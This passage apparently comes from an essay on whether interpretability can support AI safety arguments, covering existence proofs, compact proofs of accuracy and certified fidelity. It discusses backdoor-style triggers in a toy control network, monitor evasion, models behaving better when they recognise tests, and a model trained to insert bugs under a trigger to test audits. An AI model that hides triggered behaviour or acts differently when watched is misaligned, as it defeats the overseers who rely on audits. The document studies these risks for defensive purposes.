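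Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it beat the earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The price task shows why testing on changed inputs matters. The probe scored higher on the original prices, at 0.955 against 0.907 for the simulation. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while the simulation lost only about 0.05. The probe had learned signs of a right answer that held only for the prices it was trained on.

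The advantage was smaller for the last two tasks in the table, for which researchers know only fragments of an algorithm. In the last row, the advantage was 0.033, which is less than the variation between runs. The method also predicts only whether an answer is right, not which mistake the model will make.

These results are some evidence that the located variables are not parasites, since there is no particular reason to expect a direction the model ignores to have the wrong value when the answer is wrong. They also show that interchange intervention accuracy is not enough. Locations with higher accuracy generally predicted better, but only until the accuracy came close to 100%. Some locations in early layers had high accuracy but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two locations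 are equally accurate under swaps, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

A map powerful enough to run the algorithm could pass this test even if it revealed nothing about how the model reaches its answers. Suppose the map identifies the new input from its activations and computes the right answer itself. After the swap, the model gives that right answer. If the model's own answer to the new input was wrong, the two answers differ, and the method correctly predicts an error. Huang and colleagues used rotations, which cannot do this so easily. A test on new inputs therefore still needs a restriction on the map.

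### Experiments that separate rival accounts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take lessons from neuroscience about inferring a mechanism from such findings. One is that finding information in a system does not show that the system uses it. Another is that showing that a part matters does not show what it does. When researchers briefly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would have misled researchers about what the silenced region does.

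Hu and colleagues recommend deriving different predictions from rival accounts and choosing an intervention that separates them. In mice waiting to make a movement, activity in a region on each side of the brain predicts which movement will follow. The two sides might sustain this activity independently, back each other up, or depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal afterwards, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side can therefore keep the activity going and restore it in the other.

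The XOR network allows a similar experiment. If it reads out a finished answer from h1, overwriting h1 should decide the output, and overwriting h2 should have no effect on it. Both predictions are correct, which rules out the proposal that the network compares a first bit stored in h2 with something in h1. But the experiment cannot refute someone who claims only that the first bit is stored under some map, because that claim implies nothing about the effect of overwriting either unit.

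Several kinds of test could therefore bring a how-possibly explanation of a network closer to a how-actually explanation:

| Test | What it can separate | Needs a located variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on a new kind of input | A general rule from a list of memorised cases | No |
| Look for inputs with the same activations | Algorithms that need a certain detail from those that do not | No |
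| Train the same map to produce an effect that the algorithm does not explain | A real variable from a link made by the map | Yes |
| Remove the variable's directions | Information the network uses from information it merely contains | Yes |
| Copy the variable from changed inputs into familiar ones | A variable the network relies on generally from one tied to the original inputs | Yes |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A network may compensate for what was removed, and a flexible map may pass the last test by performing the computation itself. An account that passes several tests is harder to dismiss, because each guards against a different mistake. Someone who has only the existence proof can carry out the first two tests, but neither requires the proof.

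## Whether the proof can support a safety argument

People who have to decide whether a network is safe to use want to know what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Matching the network to an algorithm seems to tell them, because a person can read an algorithm and look for harmful steps. The simplest argument of this kind has three lines:

1. Under some map, the network matches a benign algorithm.
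2. A network that matches a benign algorithm behaves as that algorithm would.
3. So the network will not do anything harmful.

The existence proof can supply the first line of the safety argument. But any match between a network and an algorithm is relative to a particular list of inputs, and the argument works only if that list includes every input the network will receive.

### One untested input

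Suppose a network decides whether a machine may keep running. It reads four binary sensors, arranged in two pairs, and the sensors in each pair should agree. The benign algorithm checks whether the left pair matches (B1) and whether the right pair matches (B2), and lets the machine run only if both do. The harmful algorithm does the same but has an extra variable, T, which is 1 if the input is (1, 0, 1, 1) and 0 otherwise. When T is 1, it lets the machine run regardless of B1 and B2.

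| Input | B1, B2 | T | Benign algorithm | Harmful algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0 | run | run |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0 | stop | stop |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | stop | run |

Testers try fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and happen to leave out (1, 0, 1, 1), the trigger. The network answers all fifteen correctly. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, then on these fifteen inputs some map matches the network to the benign algorithm and some map matches it to the harmful one.

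Even if researchers had found a simple linear map and checked every swap, their results would fit both algorithms equally well. The fifteen inputs give 225 combinations of base and source for each variable. T is 0 for all fifteen inputs, so every swap of B1 or B2 has the same result in both algorithms, and every swap of T replaces 0 with 0.

Now suppose we apply the theorem to all sixteen inputs. The theorem covers only algorithms that agree with the network when nobody intervenes, so we can apply it to the benign algorithm only if we already know that the network stops the machine on the trigger, which is what we were trying to show. With sixteen inputs, we can run the network on the last one, and then we don't need the match. A language model with a vocabulary of 260,000 tokens has about 1.4 × 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token prompts. Nobody can run them all, and assuming that the model answers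 them all as a benign algorithm would means assuming that it is safe.

AI companies worry about triggers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment, which influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only in rare situations. It suggests roughly measuring coherence by the fraction of possible inputs that lead to misaligned computation. That fraction is one sixteenth for the harmful algorithm above, but for a language model a single prompt could be the only such input. To test its audits, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after the model had worked in several contexts with the same memory file.

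### What one successful match leaves open

The proof is more useful for criticising safety arguments than for supporting them. Suppose a company reports that a flexible map matches its network to a benign algorithm with 100% accuracy, and concludes that the network does not match any other algorithm. This conclusion does not follow if the theorem's assumptions hold, because every algorithm that gives the same outputs on the same inputs then has a perfect map too.

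The refutation does not go further than that. Suppose the company had instead allowed only rotations, shown that no rotation matches the main rival algorithms, and removed the supposed variables to see whether the behaviour changed. The theorem would not undermine any of these reasons.

If the list of inputs includes the trigger and the network responds to it by stopping the machine, the theorem no longer covers the harmful algorithm as a rival. The remaining rivals reach the same answers by different steps, which matters for safety mainly if those steps would lead to different behaviour on inputs outside the list or after further training.

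The theorem also gives no one a reason to suspect the network. A critic might tell the company that its network provably also matches a harmful algorithm on the fifteen tested inputs, but so does a network that would stop the machine on the trigger.

At most, the theorem can remove reassurance. Suppose the company lowered its estimate of the chance of a harmful trigger because of its successful match. If a flexible map would have succeeded equally often whether or not there was a trigger, the critic can fairly insist that the company return to its earlier estimate.

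### Bounds on a network's outputs

Some safety arguments require only a proof that a network's outputs are right, or right often enough, over a stated range of inputs. Such a proof does not have to identify an algorithm or locate a variable. Running the network on every input in the range would provide one, but this usually takes far too long.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could run the models on all of them and compare the results with what shorter proofs could guarantee.

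The networks solve the task by giving each number a weight and copying the numbers in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. Because the network averages what it copies, a mixture of two smaller numbers cannot push its output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. To prove that a network outputs 63 for (5, 20, 63, 12), it is enough to check inputs that keep the largest and the last number and contain at most one other value, such as (5, 5, 63, 12) and (20, 20, 63, 12). Each of these simpler inputs helps cover many others, which shortens the proof.

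| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rest of what the researchers understood | 2 million | 70.2% |

Where the researchers could not explain part of a network, they assumed that it reduced accuracy as much as possible. They also proved that, for any network, their calculation never gives a figure above the true accuracy. A mistaken interpretation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot make the guarantee false.

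Such a bound can support a safety argument because it covers untested inputs and depends on the network's actual weights. If the sensor network lets the machine run on the trigger, no valid proof can guarantee an accuracy above fifteen sixteenths. If the network stops the machine, a proof can guarantee 100%. The theorem about maps, applied to the fifteen tested inputs, gives the same result in both cases.

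A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% still leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and a trigger could be one of them. The method also needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless reply to an arbitrary request.

The method becomes harder to use as networks grow. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network may largely cancel out in practice, but unless someone can explain why, a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. With a cruder way of bounding these errors, the guaranteed accuracy for the same small transformers fell to 0.0003%.

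Later work has extended compact proofs to other networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with a type of layer that the transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns rival explanations of the same networks into proofs, so that researchers can compare how much accuracy each explanation guarantees and how much computation its proof takes to check.

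In both cases, researchers had to write the proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this, using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof bounds how far this description can be from the real activations. If a layer can multiply an existing error by at most K, and the description adds a new error e at that layer, then

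new bound = K × old bound + e

If K is 2 and e is the same at every layer, the bound after ten layers is 1,023e. A description can therefore be fairly accurate at each layer and still guarantee nothing about the output. The researchers obtained informative bounds for single layers of a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives estimates instead of guarantees. The method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and uses the weights to approximate how the activations are distributed at each layer, without running any inputs through the network. When the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough, it needs less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows with the width.

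The method's advantage over random sampling is larger for rarer outputs, which matters for triggers. Random sampling takes about a billion inputs, on average, to find a one-in-a-billion failure once. Wu and colleagues hope that methods like theirs will help developers train models with far fewer rare catastrophic failures. So far they have mainly shown that the method works for networks with random weights and random inputs.

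Other researchers prove claims about circuits within a network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied a model about the size of GPT-2 Small that has to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. A circuit with three connections passed four checks on a list of 1,280 prompts:

- It gave the right answer on every prompt.
- Changes that should not matter did not affect its answers.
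- Every connection was needed for at least one prompt.
- Small disturbances near the end of the computation did not change its answers.

The guarantee covers only those 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. It also applies to an altered model, in which Somani replaced some learned parts with short programs. The same approach worked much less well for brackets, although the task has the same structure. The only exact circuit for brackets kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between words.

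*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses continuous regions of inputs instead of lists, and finds circuits in image-recognition networks that provably agree with the whole network throughout a region. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such work certifies the behaviour of a network or circuit without establishing that the circuit is the only correct one. Certifying behaviour is enough for an argument about outputs, even if other circuits are also correct.

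### Interventions that someone can perform

Developers also want to watch for dangerous internal states, change them, and certify claims about them. The existence proof doesn't help with these tasks because each requires specifying the internal state.

Someone has to know which activations to read as T to monitor the sensor network for the trigger, and which to overwrite to disable it by keeping T at 0. A map built as a table from all sixteen inputs would identify both, but it would be pointless as a monitor. It would identify the input and look up T, when anyone could check the four sensors for (1, 0, 1, 1) directly. A table built from the fifteen tested inputs would be worse, because T would be 0 in every entry.

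Even when we know what to read in a model's internal activity, people can sometimes evade the monitors that read it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore look for guarantees about what a monitor reads. Many monitors use a stand-in, a simpler network trained to imitate or reconstruct part of a model using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff use a verification program to prove that the stand-in's error stays within a limit δ across a whole region of activations, including those produced by rewordings of a sentence.

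When Ladner and Althoff trained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 with this goal in mind, the limit they could prove fell by about 90%. But they could guarantee for only two or three of a sentence's twenty most active features that the feature would remain among the most active after rewording. This may be partly because the model itself is sensitive to wording. The verification programs also cannot yet compute how a region of inputs passes through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff had to construct a separate region for each layer.

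Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain than proofs, but they too require a map. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sets out what such a guarantee has to specify when it says how well an algorithm or a simplified network matches the original:

- which inputs it covers, and how often each occurs
- which interventions it covers, and how often each occurs
- a score between 0 and 1 for the result of each test
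- the maps that translate states and interventions between the two systems

Researchers can then draw tests at random and calculate how far the average score is likely to be from the true average. In the simplest case, they fix the number of tests n in advance, and with 95% confidence the error is at most

√( ln(40) / 2n )

An error of at most 0.05 requires 738 tests, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445. Researchers who keep checking the results and stop when they like what they see cannot use this formula. Asiaee provides wider intervals that stay valid however often they check, and another method that narrows the intervals when the scores vary little.

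One of Asiaee's experiments shows why the claim must specify the interventions. The original network recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. A reduced version keeps the 256 units whose activations vary most. Each test takes two images and, in both networks, swaps the values of some of these 256 units between the images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. A developer who reported only the first figure could make the reduced network look like a much better description of the original than it is.

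Fidelity also depends on how it is scored. In a separate comparison with a 50% chance of swapping, fidelity was 0.674 when scored by how often the outputs agreed and 0.578 when scored by comparing the probabilities that the networks assigned to each answer.

Someone who has only the existence proof could choose the inputs and the score but could not run any of the tests. Even a complete certificate concerns an average over inputs. If a trigger appears in one in a million inputs, a network can fail on every one of them and still be right 99.9999% of the time. Asiaee also stresses that the method estimates a stated quantity and does not show that the algorithm captures the network's real causal structure.

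### Weak evidence in combination

A defender of interpretability can reply that a safety case does not need a perfect description of the network. A partial description without a full justification may still help if other evidence supports the same conclusion. Suppose a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 27. If one flaw would make all three results misleading, for instance because the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, passing all three may be little better evidence of safety than passing one.

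This is a good reason to use interpretability alongside behavioural tests, since the two may fail in different ways. It does not apply to a bare existence proof, which leaves the odds unchanged no matter how much other evidence there is.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much weight one developer puts on interpretability. In April 2026 the company judged the overall risk of harmful autonomous actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about a later report, it has since raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

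The April assessment separates whether the model would attempt something harmful from whether the attempt would succeed. On the first question, Anthropic lists its alignment audit, trial use by staff, checks on training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability is not listed separately. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" it has done on recent models, which suggests that interpretability plays a supporting role.

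Interpretability contributes more to the question of whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition and measured the model's behaviour. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The researchers could specify, carry out and measure this intervention, unlike those in the existence proof.

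Even so, Anthropic counts the result as only "some evidence" against misalignment that appears when the model thinks a situation is real. It has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misalignment. Its main safeguard against it is to monitor the model while staff use it for real work, because these situations are not tests. Anthropic also relies more on this monitoring for misalignment with a narrow trigger, since an audit may never include the input that sets it off.
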